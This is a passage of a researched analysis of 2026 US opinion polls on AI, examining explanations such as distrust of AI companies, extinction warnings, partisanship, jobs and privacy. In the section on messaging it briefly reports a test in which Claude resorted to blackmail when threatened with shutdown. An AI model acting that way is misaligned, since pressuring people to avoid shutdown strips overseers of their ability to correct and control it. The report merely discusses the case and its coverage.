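Kendal is clearly right that trust is low. The results for young adults also fit the claim that distrust of companies causes dislike of AI, since their trust fell by 10 points while the share who saw more harm than good rose by 11. But dislike of AI could instead be causing the distrust. Young adults became much more worried about jobs over the same year, and someone who dislikes AI for that reason may trust businesses less for using it.

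Trust was even lower in 2023 and 2024 than in 2026, so it rose for two years before slipping. That doesn't fit Kendal's explanation well, because we'd expect a steadier decline if the industry had been steadily earning distrust. The poll question also covers any business that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets, so it doesn't isolate trust in the companies that build it.

A CNBC poll of 18- to 34-year-olds asked more directly about the people building AI. Most respondents didn't trust nine named AI leaders to "act responsibly," according to Сизов (2026) in *ШІ не може завоювати прихильність людей*. The poll came out in August, five months after NBC's, and doesn't show whether the leaders' own actions caused the distrust.

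The publicity firm Edelman also found that among Americans who rarely use AI, 70% cited trust as an obstacle, compared with 55% who cited a lack of motivation or access. The computer scientist Andrew Ng discussed these figures in *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It*, a letter to readers of his newsletter. "Trust" could mean trust in AI's makers or in its answers.

The evidence for Kendal's account of conservative distrust is weaker. Republicans trusted businesses' use of AI more than any other political group in Gallup's survey, and they viewed AI much more favorably than Democrats did in NBC's poll. We'd expect the reverse if anger about censorship and ESG were a main cause. Republicans' trust did fall the most, so the resentment may be growing. Another article in The Blaze describes the fear behind it that AI companies could deny their tools to lawful groups whose views they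 dislike, but says such worries "still feel theoretical" to many people.

### Distrust that goes beyond AI

NBC's poll suggests that much of the distrust isn't specific to AI. Hart Research Associates/Public Opinion Strategies asked 625 of the voters whether the very rich and powerful are above the law and protect each other, and 84% agreed. In the full sample, 59% agreed that the country's economic and political systems are "stacked against people like me." That matches the highest figure in the questionnaire's results for this question since 1988, recorded in April 1992, long before today's chatbots. Only 22% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the Supreme Court.

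People with these views might see AI as one more project that benefits the rich at their expense. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun describing a similar view of AI as "an elite political project to be resisted." If that attitude explains AI's low rating, the public may have been inclined to distrust the industry before it arrived.

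But 84% of voters believed the rich and powerful are above the law, so that belief can't explain much of why some like AI and others don't. Since 26% felt positive about AI, at least about 10% of voters must have both liked AI and held that belief, which is nearly four in 10 of those who liked AI.

The statement about stacked systems would make a better test, because opinion on it is more evenly divided. About 590 voters agreed and 380 disagreed, so the pollsters could compare AI's net score in the two groups. Using the variance of 0.68 calculated earlier for AI ratings, the margin of error on the difference would be

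1.96 × √(0.68 / 590 + 0.68 / 380) ≈ 0.106

or about 11 points. A much lower score among those who agreed would suggest that general distrust matters. NBC doesn't appear to have published this comparison.

The Washington Times reported on a survey by the pollster Rasmussen and Kendal's own institute, Heartland. It found that a large share of likely voters under 40 would let AI make governing decisions. This is surprising given how negatively young voters in the NBC poll rated AI. Perhaps many young people dislike AI but distrust politicians even more.

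Writers well outside The Blaze share the worry about concentrated power. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, argued that a small number of private firms are writing the rules of American political life without citizens' input. On the right, the America First Policy Institute's *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI* argues that companies' incentives make them poor guardians of human flourishing, and calls for antitrust enforcement and rules against discrimination by AI models. In another column, Kendal describes finding common ground with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Many voters may share these writers' concern, but the writers' agreement doesn't show that the concern affected the poll.

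### Can warnings of catastrophe change opinion?

Experiments suggest that warnings can make people more negative about AI, at least for a short time. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 97 people excerpts from articles about AI's catastrophic risks, including one that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the readers rated AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing.

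The evidence that views of AI's social impact changed was extremely strong. The results were about 147,000 times as likely if opinion had shifted as if it hadn't (a measure called a Bayes factor). That number measures the strength of the evidence for a shift, not how large the shift was. The researchers compared people only with their own earlier answers, so some may have changed their ratings because they guessed what the study was about.

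The warnings made the same readers think worse of AI, but they didn't assign noticeably more responsibility to developers for harms involving it. This is a small point against Kendal. However, the questions about responsibility used examples like a restaurant chatbot giving the wrong opening hours, which is far less serious than human extinction.

Headlines seem to have a modest effect on views of AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants. Some participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short text. In two of the experiments, this raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. People still considered immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses more likely.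 The study measured 19 outcomes, but trust in AI companies was not among them.

A longer and more personal argument can also change minds. On March 11, 2026, eight days after NBC finished its interviews, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after the talk. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimated chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

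We can learn little about ordinary voters from that audience, because people had chosen to attend a talk about extinction and many were already convinced. Newcomers changed their minds most, which is the most useful result. Of the 15 who had heard "a little" about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. If this holds more widely, warnings could affect the many voters who have barely thought about AI. Social pressure may also have raised the estimates, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

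Kendal's argument is about warnings from people who build AI, and none of these studies isolated the effect of that source. A direct test would give people the same warning from either an AI company's chief executive or an independent professor, then ask them to rate both AI and the company. Hearing a candid executive might make people trust AI less but trust the executive more.

Kendal also chose alarming numbers. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares cite, the median estimate of the same extinction or disempowerment risk was 5%, although the average was 16%. Hinton left Google in 2023, so his warning is hardly an example of the industry's current conduct.

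Timing is another reason to doubt that talk of extinction was the main cause. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement about extinction risk in May 2023, but the share of Americans in the Bentley-Gallup surveys who thought AI did more harm than good then fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. It rose to 39% in 2026, after Amodei predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Warnings about work may therefore have mattered more than warnings about extinction, although plenty else changed that year. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* similarly argues that extinction messages haven't produced lasting public action, while concern rises when people hear about nearer harms.

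More people may have taken the extreme warnings seriously since then. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on a Politico poll from September in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity.

### The view that AI has a messaging problem

Several industry and government figures agree that warnings damaged AI's image, but conclude that people should stop making them. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, was among the most outspoken. In November 2025, he blamed public distrust on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by wealthy donors (Fortune, 2025). *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reports that he called such pessimism a "self-inflicted injury" to the country. By March, he was blaming AI executives, saying on a podcast that "they're scaring the bejeezus out of the public," according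 to Axios.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar case throughout the first half of 2026. In January, TechSpot reported his complaint that "very well-respected people" had done "a lot of damage" with a "doomer narrative," though he also thought it too simplistic to dismiss their views entirely. On March 19, he was milder in Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026), saying, "Warning is good, scaring is less good." By May he was harsher, calling predictions of human extinction or the loss of half of entry-level jobs "ridiculous" (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*).

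OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, called some of the public conversation about AI "not necessarily responsible" in April, after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home. He also urged companies to explain how AI will benefit people's families (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*).

Ng blames journalists as well as companies. His example is a *60 Minutes* report on an Anthropic test in which Claude resorted to blackmail when threatened with shutdown. Researchers had worked hard to set up a situation that pushed the model toward blackmail, and Ng argues that the coverage made the behavior seem spontaneous. This could have misled viewers, but Ng gives no evidence of how many changed their opinion of AI because of it.

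The experiments partly support the messaging view, since frightening articles did make readers more negative. But in their main experiment, Hou and colleagues gave the other 718 participants neutral explanations of AI, half of which used humanlike language, such as describing how models "think," and the wording made little or no difference. This suggests that better phrasing may not fix the problem. If substance matters more than style, executives would have to make less frightening predictions, which would be dishonest if they believed the frightening ones.

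The warnings also have a commercial reason. Axios points out that portraying AI as powerful and dangerous suggests that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps them raise money. Huang and Sacks have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, and Sacks linked pessimism to state regulations that he opposed. All of them could still be right, but their motives are a reason to want better evidence than their statements.

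Kendal would probably answer that the messaging view proves his point, because the people who frightened the public run the companies and so caused the damage themselves. Gizmodo made this reply to Lehane, noting that executives who once warned the world about AI's dangers were now telling everyone to calm down. Kendal also objects to executives "betting civilization on tools they admit they don't fully control," which they could keep doing even if they changed their message.

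MIT Technology Review offered a version of Kendal's argument that doesn't depend on catastrophe. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), the magazine believes that people are frustrated less with AI itself than with companies' efforts to push it into every part of life. That would help explain why so many people use AI and still dislike it, but it is the magazine's interpretation, not a survey finding.

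### Would Kendal's remedy help?

A public commitment to free speech, liberty and autonomy addresses only some of the causes Kendal lists. It might reassure people who worry about censorship or control, but it would do nothing for people who fear losing their jobs. It could also make slop worse if companies took free speech to mean letting people generate whatever they like.

Kendal also compares the protections he wants to the Bill of Rights and asserts that voters in both parties want AI that protects speech. That may be true, but people who support free speech in general can still disagree about what a company should do. In its quarrel with the Pentagon, Anthropic took roughly the kind of public stand on liberty that Kendal recommends, yet most Republicans in the Change Research poll sided with Hegseth.

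A pledge also depends on people believing it, and they are less likely to believe companies they already distrust. Kendal seems to recognize this in another column, where he argues that "total non-engagement" by lawmakers would let someone else set the basic rules of AI. Enforceable rules would give people something to rely on besides a company's word, though many of the voters NBC polled had doubts about the politicians who would write them.

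## Newsmax and YourTango on unease in both parties

Kendal thought that left and right each had their own reasons to distrust AI companies. Newsmax and YourTango instead stressed that both sides are uneasy about AI itself. In YourTango's March 31 article, Laura Lomas wrote that Americans agree on their dislike of AI "no matter which side of the aisle they find themselves on."

NBC's results by party don't support that. According to Smith, 56% of Democrats viewed AI negatively and 20% positively, while Republicans split evenly, 33% to 33%. Independents were 48% negative and 26% positive. Lomas didn't mention these figures. The article's headline, in which "most Americans" agree that AI is "the absolute worst," overstates the results even for voters as a whole, since fewer than half viewed AI negatively.

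Republicans and Democrats could still agree about AI in other ways. Voters might trust neither party to handle it, or those in both parties might want more regulation. People can hold either view without disliking AI. For example, someone who happily uses a chatbot every day may still want strict rules for the company that runs it.

### The reasons Lomas gave

Several of Lomas's reasons also appear in other articles. Technology companies are spending heavily on AI while jobs disappear, and nobody seems to have a plan to protect workers. Films have taught people to fear robots, and it is hard to tell real images and videos from fake ones. Lomas was more careful about jobs than most, citing a 2025 MIT study to argue that the fear "may be overblown but not exactly unwarranted." New technology has eliminated many jobs and created others, but companies aren't necessarily hiring for the new ones.

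Lomas also blamed the way companies build AI into almost every app. The article cites a survey of 6,000 consumers in which 33% thought they used AI and over 77% actually did. The 33% figure is probably old or based on a narrow definition, because 56% of voters in the NBC poll said they had used an AI platform recently. Unnoticed AI is also an odd explanation for dislike, since people can't resent what they haven't noticed.

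AI that people notice and can't avoid is a more plausible cause of the unease. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 31% of employed people in a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults said their job required them to use AI. The share of all adults who felt angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the July survey. The survey summary doesn't show whether people whose jobs required AI were more likely to be angry about it.

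Rex Woodbury, whom Lomas calls a tech expert, offers another explanation. He noted that ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when most Americans felt lousy about the economy. If the economy had given AI a lasting bad first impression, we'd expect AI to have been unpopular from the start. But in the Napolitan surveys, opinion of AI improved between 2023 and July 2025 before it fell back. Unhappiness about the economy in 2022 can't easily explain a drop that began almost three years later.

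Woodbury also said AI makes people "feel inferior on the things they take the most pride in." This might be true of illustrators or programmers, but NBC's pollsters found that dislike of AI falls as education rises, and highly educated people presumably take as much pride in their mental work as anyone.

None of these causes is obviously partisan, which fits Lomas's argument, but Democrats and Republicans may not worry about them equally. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens conducted between February 17 and March 20, 2026, a period that includes all of NBC's interviewing. Among those with jobs, 50% of Democrats worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, compared with 32% of Republicans.

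### How much of the low score came from Democrats?

Each party's contribution to AI's net score of -20 is its share of the sample multiplied by its own net score. The Democrats' contribution depends on whether NBC counts independents who lean Democratic as Democrats, which its story doesn't make clear. In the questionnaire from Hart Research Associates/Public Opinion Strategies, Democrats make up 42% of the sample with leaners and 30% without.

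| Group | Net favorability of AI | Share of sample, leaners counted as partisans | Points contributed | Share of sample, leaners counted as independents | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | -36 | 42% | -15.1 | 30% | -10.8 |
| Independents | -22 | 12% | -2.6 | 35% | -7.7 |
| Republicans | 0 | 42% | 0 | 31% | 0 |
| Total | | 96% | -17.8 | 96% | -18.5 |

Democrats account for about 15 of the 20 points if leaners count as partisans, and about 11 if they don't. The figures are approximate, and the groups' combined total falls short of -20 either way, because NBC rounded its percentages and gave no rating for the 4% of voters who named some other affiliation or weren't sure.

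Republicans' positive and negative ratings of AI cancelled out, so they contributed nothing to the net score. They still made up roughly 22% to 30% of the voters who viewed AI negatively, depending on how leaners are counted.

The 36-point gap between the parties is much too large to be chance, since its margin of error is about 11 points with leaners and 13 without. Republicans' own score could be up to nine points above or below zero, so they may mildly dislike AI.

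The headlines about AI being less popular than ICE depended heavily on Democrats' ratings. AI scored zero among Republicans, which would have put it third among the 14 names if every voter had rated it that way, behind only the pope and Stephen Colbert. The Democrats' score, applied to all voters, would have put it second to last, ahead of only Iran.

### Worry crosses party lines more than dislike does

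Republicans look more negative when pollsters ask about worry or harm instead of feelings. NBC's question about risks and benefits might have shown this too, but Smith didn't report those answers by party.

The tables in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) show that, in both parties, more people expected AI to have a negative impact on the US over the next 10 years than a positive one. Among Republicans, 35% expected a negative impact and 23% a positive one. Among Democrats, the figures were 47% and 12%.

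These results depend partly on who counts as a partisan. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center republished the same spring interviews in August, it kept people's answers but sorted them into parties differently, and the number of independents rose from 115 to 162. Republicans' net expectation went from -12 to -17, and independents' from -36 to -23.

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported on a September poll by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. The poll found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. Only 8% of adults thought it was developing too slowly.

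An older survey found almost no difference between the parties. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that half of each party felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life the previous June.

| Survey | Negative answer | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51 | 50 | 1 |
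| Annenberg, February to March 2026 | Expect a negative impact on the US | 47 | 35 | 12 |
| NBC, February to March 2026 | Negative feelings | 56 | 33 | 23 |
| NBC Decision Desk, September 2026 | More worried than excited | 77 | 64 | 13 |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Developing too fast | 76 | 54 | 22 |

The questions differ too much for the table to show a trend. But in all four 2026 surveys, Democrats were clearly more negative than Republicans. A Fox News poll in April found that 53% of Republicans viewed AI favorably, while 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents viewed it unfavorably.

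It is therefore reasonable to say that voters in both parties are uneasy about AI, but not that both parties dislike it, since a person can be uneasy without being hostile. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that AI was "wonderful for certain applications" but could make people lazy and weaken personal connections. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that the speed of development didn't really bother Opp. In NBC's poll, someone with those views might have chosen "somewhat positive," "neutral" or "somewhat negative."

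### Neither party has won voters' trust on AI

The case that voters in both parties distrust politicians is stronger. Bill McInturff called the issue "up for grabs" because the voters NBC polled were almost evenly split over which party would handle it better.

The parties also tied on the economy, at 40% each, but far fewer people picked a side on AI. Only 39% chose either party on AI, compared with 80% on the economy and 72% on crime, the issue with the next-lowest total.

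McInturff's description still fitted six months later. In the AP-NORC poll reported by Labow, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) described a New York Times/Siena poll from the same month in which Republicans had a small lead. Because the two polls disagree about which party is ahead, neither party can have gained much of an advantage.

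Ortutay and Sanders reported that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in 10 of each said neither party was. This is good evidence that the distrust is bipartisan, because many supporters of each party doubted their own party.

Trump had little advantage on AI either, as 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, criticized Trump for opposing regulation but doubted that Democrats would do better. "You're all just sitting there," she said of politicians in Washington.

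But people take sides more readily when a pollster names politicians. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled a list of issues better or worse than Trump. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats said Harris would have done better, compared with 8% of Republicans. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who worked on the survey, called the "relative lack of partisan polarization" striking, because this 65-point gap was the smallest for any issue tested.

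The word "relative" matters there because the center's announcement compared AI with immigration, inflation and the economy, where the gaps were 75 or 76 points. Its full tables also include prescription drug prices, where the gap was 66 points, one point larger than for AI, a difference that could easily be chance. AI did get the most "about the same" answers, at 24%, but prescription drug prices came second with 19%.

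The Annenberg and NBC results can both be right. NBC let voters say that neither party was good, and a third of them did. Annenberg offered no such option and asked people to compare two politicians they already had strong opinions about. Many Democrats who were unimpressed by their own party on AI probably still thought Harris would have been better than Trump.

### Most people in both parties want more regulation

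The claim that the parties agree is strongest on regulation. In the spring Annenberg survey, 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans.

The Republican majority in that survey is less secure than it looks. Annenberg reports a design effect of 1.68, meaning that weighting increased the variance of its results by 68%. If the same design effect applies to the 519 Republicans, the margin of error on their 53% is

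1.96 × √(1.68 × 0.53 × 0.47 / 519) ≈ 0.056

or 5.6 points, so the true figure could have been a little below half. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked again in June and July, 58% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats answered "too little." At 58%, the Republican majority is outside the margin of error, though the five-point rise could be chance.

In the spring, few people in either party thought there was too much regulation (7% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats). The parties differed more over the current amount, which satisfied 39% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats.

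Other surveys have found similar agreement:

- Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI because of its potential risks.
- The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported on a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group. In it, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before companies release them widely.
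- In the March survey by the Napolitan News Service, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to see limited regulation as the bigger risk.

Support for regulation is poor evidence that people dislike AI. Annenberg found that 57% of people who expected AI's good and bad effects to balance out still thought the government had done too little. Even among the 84 people who expected a very positive impact, 43% thought so. People may like AI and still want more rules for it, just as many keen travelers support safety standards for aircraft.

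People also disagree about what the rules should achieve. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm, while Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with countries like China. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. A law that slowed data center construction could therefore divide people who all want more regulation, because it would affect both the environment and economic growth.

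Many people haven't thought about the details. When Annenberg asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% weren't sure. Republicans also favored federal leadership, by 48% to 15%.

### Why did the parties switch places?

Democrats only recently became the more skeptical party. From 2021 until its June 2025 survey, the Pew Research Center found Republicans more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. Pew found the parties level in June 2025, nine months before the NBC poll, and Lomas's claim of agreement would have been closer to the truth then.

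The Rutgers survey shows the reversal most clearly. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans. By the summer of 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. Overall confidence barely moved and stood at 46%, so the change is visible only in the results by party.

Rutgers recruited its participants from online panels instead of drawing a random sample, which makes the exact percentages less reliable. But a bias that stayed the same between surveys wouldn't make the parties trade places. Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the report, called the reversal "surprising" and didn't suggest a cause.

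The Washington Times (2026) pointed to a plausible explanation, noting that views of AI companies had diverged under a new administration that promotes AI, cuts regulation and has reversed earlier federal oversight. If people trust a technology more when their own party is in charge of it, Republicans should have become more confident after Trump took office, and Democrats less.

Other findings fit this explanation. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Answers to that question depend partly on who runs the government, so they were likely to change with the president. Answers to the Rutgers question may change for the same reason, since people might judge whether AI will "act in the public interest" by who controls it.

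Views of particular companies have also become more partisan. In a reputation survey reported by Axios (2026), OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The partisan gap for Anthropic, which had fought the administration over military use of its models, was only one point. This suggests that people's views depend partly on how a company gets along with Trump. Other factors seem to matter too, since Democrats didn't rate Anthropic much higher than Republicans did.

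Trump opposes slowing down AI development because of competition with China, but 54% of Republicans think the technology is developing too fast, and most want more regulation. Partisan loyalty may have made Republicans warmer toward AI without changing what they want the government to do about it.

Age and sex can't explain the switch. Democratic voters are younger and more likely to be women, and both young voters and women under 50 rated AI poorly in NBC's poll, which probably accounts for some of the gap in March 2026. But Democrats were also younger and more female in late 2024, when they had more confidence in AI than Republicans did. People changing parties could have contributed, but a lot of them would have had to change to move both parties by more than 10 points in under two years.

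If Democrats soured on AI partly because Trump embraced it, some of AI's low rating in the NBC poll had a partisan cause, which is almost the opposite of what Lomas described. That reaction can't explain the whole rating, because if Democrats had split evenly on AI, as Republicans did, its net score would still have been between -5 and -9, instead of -20.

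## Surveys that asked about specific worries

In 2026, other pollsters asked about three worries that NBC didn't ask voters about: electricity bills, privacy and the military's use of AI. Their results show how common each worry is, but it is much harder to tell from them which worries made people dislike AI.

### Quinnipiac on jobs, data centers and the military

Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,397 adults by phone from March 19 to 23, about two weeks after NBC finished polling. The Quinnipiac poll's margin of error, including the effect of weighting, was 3.3 points. The pollsters asked whether advances in AI would likely decrease the number of job opportunities, increase it or not make much of a difference. Seventy percent expected a decrease, 7% an increase and 18% not much of a difference. In Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, 56% expected a decrease.

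People worried much less about their own jobs. Only 30% of employed people were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete. White-collar workers were more concerned than blue-collar workers (32% to 22%), yet fewer of them thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives (50% to 59%). Both gaps are close to the margin of error, but they fit poorly with the idea that people dislike AI because it threatens their own job. The results for women fit that idea better. Thirty-nine percent of employed women were concerned about their own job, compared with 23% of employed men, and women were also 12 points more likely to expect more harm than good in their daily lives.

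Respondents opposed using AI to select military targets by 51% to 36%. The question was about AI itself selecting targets, which goes further than any use officials described in Iran. Opposition was 72% among Democrats and 27% among Republicans, a 45-point gap, compared with seven points on harm in daily life. Many people's answers may have partly reflected their views of the war or the president.

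The pollsters also found that 65% of adults opposed having an AI data center in their community. When the interviewer read these opponents three possible reasons, 72% said yes to electricity costs, 64% to water use and 41% to noise. Only opponents heard the list, so the 72% amounts to about 47% of all adults.

The breakdown by age is useful because NBC's youngest voters were so negative about AI.

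| Generation | AI will do more harm than good in daily life (%) | AI will decrease job opportunities (%) | Oppose the military using AI to select targets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z (born 1997–2008) | 55 | 81 | 69 |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 52 | 71 | 60 |
| Gen X (1965–1980) | 57 | 67 | 47 |
| Baby boomers (1946–1964) | 58 | 66 | 40 |
| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 48 | 57 | 32 |

Gen Z was no more likely than baby boomers to expect harm in daily life. It was much more pessimistic about jobs, which fits Micah Roberts's explanation of the NBC poll. But opposition to military targeting fell even more steeply with age, so the age pattern supports Futurism's explanation at least as well as Roberts's.

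The share of all adults expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life had risen 11 points since April 2025, but in households earning less than $50,000 it only rose from 59% to 60%. Most of the increase therefore came from people with higher incomes. This is evidence against electricity bills as the reason, since higher bills hurt people with low incomes most. It fits fear about jobs somewhat better, because better-paid work tends to be more exposed to AI. However, results for income groups are noisy, and poorer people were already so negative that their share had less room to rise.

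### Fox News on what AI helps and hurts

The Fox News poll is the closest in design to NBC's. A Democratic and a Republican firm interviewed 1,001 registered voters from April 17 to 20, by phone or through a survey sent by text. The margin of error was 3 points. They asked whether AI mostly helps, mostly hurts, or makes no difference to each of six things.

| Area | Hurts (%) | Helps (%) | No difference (%) |
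|---|---|---|---|
| People's privacy | 63 | 13 | 23 |
| US job creation | 56 | 21 | 21 |
| The national economy | 42 | 27 | 30 |
| People's daily lives | 38 | 33 | 28 |
| The voter's own life | 30 | 26 | 43 |
| US competitiveness | 32 | 38 | 29 |

Overall, 43% of voters in the Fox News poll viewed AI favorably and 54% unfavorably. The net score of -11 is nine points better than NBC's, probably because few people gave Fox News a neutral answer. If opinion didn't change between the two polls, about two-thirds of the voters who would have given NBC a neutral answer but gave Fox News a definite one were favorable.

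Voters were much less negative about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on the country. Since 54% viewed AI unfavorably and only 30% said it hurt them personally, at least 24% of voters disliked AI without reporting personal harm, which is at least four in 10 of those who disliked it. Explanations based on harm people have already suffered from AI, such as a lost job or a higher bill, can't easily account for these voters.

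### The polls from September and October

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted companies to slow AI development rather than stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances but concerned about jobs.

Quinnipiac University got similar results in a poll released on September 30. Thirty percent wanted US companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted the companies to slow down. Seventy-three percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

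On October 21, several outlets reported that 57% of Americans viewed AI negatively. The number came from a poll that Ipsos conducted for ABC News and The Washington Post, using the online panel KnowledgePanel. *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026), a summary by the radio station 720 The Voice, gives the sample as 2,545 adults interviewed from October 9 to 13, with a margin of error of 2 points.

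"Viewed negatively" is a loose description. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, while 50% said it was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. So comparing the 57% with NBC's 46% doesn't prove that dislike of AI grew by 11 points.

Respondents also rated the risk of several possible dangers. Seventy-three percent saw a high risk that AI would hack into secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, 54% that economic inequality would increase, and 33% that humans would go extinct. They were less impressed by the possible benefits, and 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier.

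### The March explanations and the closest survey figures

The table gives the most direct figure for each explanation.

| Explanation | Who offered it in March | Closest survey figure | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | NBC's pollsters, Futurism and others | 70% expect AI to decrease job opportunities | Quinnipiac University, March |
| Electricity bills | Futurism, Fortune | 77% worry that AI will make electricity more expensive | Reuters/Ipsos, June |
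| Military use | Futurism, Gizmodo | 51% oppose the military using AI to select targets | Quinnipiac University, March |
| Distrust of AI companies | The Blaze | 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac University, September |
| AI slop | The Blaze | | |

Some of these questions asked whether people expected something, and others asked whether they worried about it or opposed it. It is easier to reach 77% on some than on others, so the results don't form a ranking with electricity bills at the top.

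Reported distrust depends a lot on how the question is worded. In March, Quinnipiac University asked whether the people and organizations leading AI development represented the respondent's interests. Five percent said yes, 47% said no and 46% chose the option that they didn't know enough about it. The September question asked only how much trust people had in the leaders of AI companies, and 74% answered "not so much" or "none at all." Distrust may have grown over those six months, but some of the difference surely comes from people who would have said in March that they didn't know enough.

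The empty cell for slop is frustrating, because slop fits the age pattern in NBC's poll quite well. The nearest result is that 42% of adults in the March poll weren't confident they could spot a fake AI video. That is a worry about being fooled, which is different from disliking slop, because people can hate slop even when they recognize it instantly.

### Worries that the March articles mostly missed

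Privacy had the worst score of any item in the Fox News poll, 15 points worse than job creation. The March articles barely discussed it. Fortune relayed a mention of privacy from Verasight's survey, and Gizmodo included surveillance in its long list, but no outlet treated privacy as a main cause.

Education is another gap in the coverage. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 64% thought AI would do more harm than good in education, including 70% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans, compared with 55% for daily life and 45% for health care. This would have been a better example for YourTango of unease that crosses party lines than dislike of AI in general.

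Hacking was the top fear in the October poll, but that poll came seven months after NBC's, and people may not have thought much about AI hacking in March.

The share of people who say AI hurts privacy could be very high even if privacy has little to do with how they feel about AI overall. Plenty of people think their phone is bad for their privacy but wouldn't consider giving it up.

### Why a list of worries doesn't settle the cause

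People tend to agree with what a pollster suggests. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults whether AI companies were trying to encourage AI's use for each of four purposes. Seventy-eight percent said yes to replacing human workers, 78% to giving the companies more power, 71% to making scientific and medical advances and 68% to making tasks easier. At least 46% must have said yes to both making tasks easier and giving the companies more power, which is consistent because a company can want both. But a poll that asked only about replacing workers and gaining power would have made the public look much more hostile.

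The worry about jobs holds up well against this problem. Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), from a group that campaigns against big technology companies, asked 1,800 registered voters in December 2025 whether they agreed that AI would "eliminate or reduce job opportunities," and 69% did. That format invites agreement, but the result nearly matches the 70% from Quinnipiac University, whose question also let people answer that AI would increase job opportunities or make no difference. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly eight in 10 people in the Bentley-Gallup survey expected fewer jobs over the next decade.

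It's less clear that young people are the most worried about jobs. Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation in the March poll, but CBS News found in May that younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce jobs. This disagreement matters more than a difference of a few points in the overall figure, because Roberts's explanation relies heavily on young voters.

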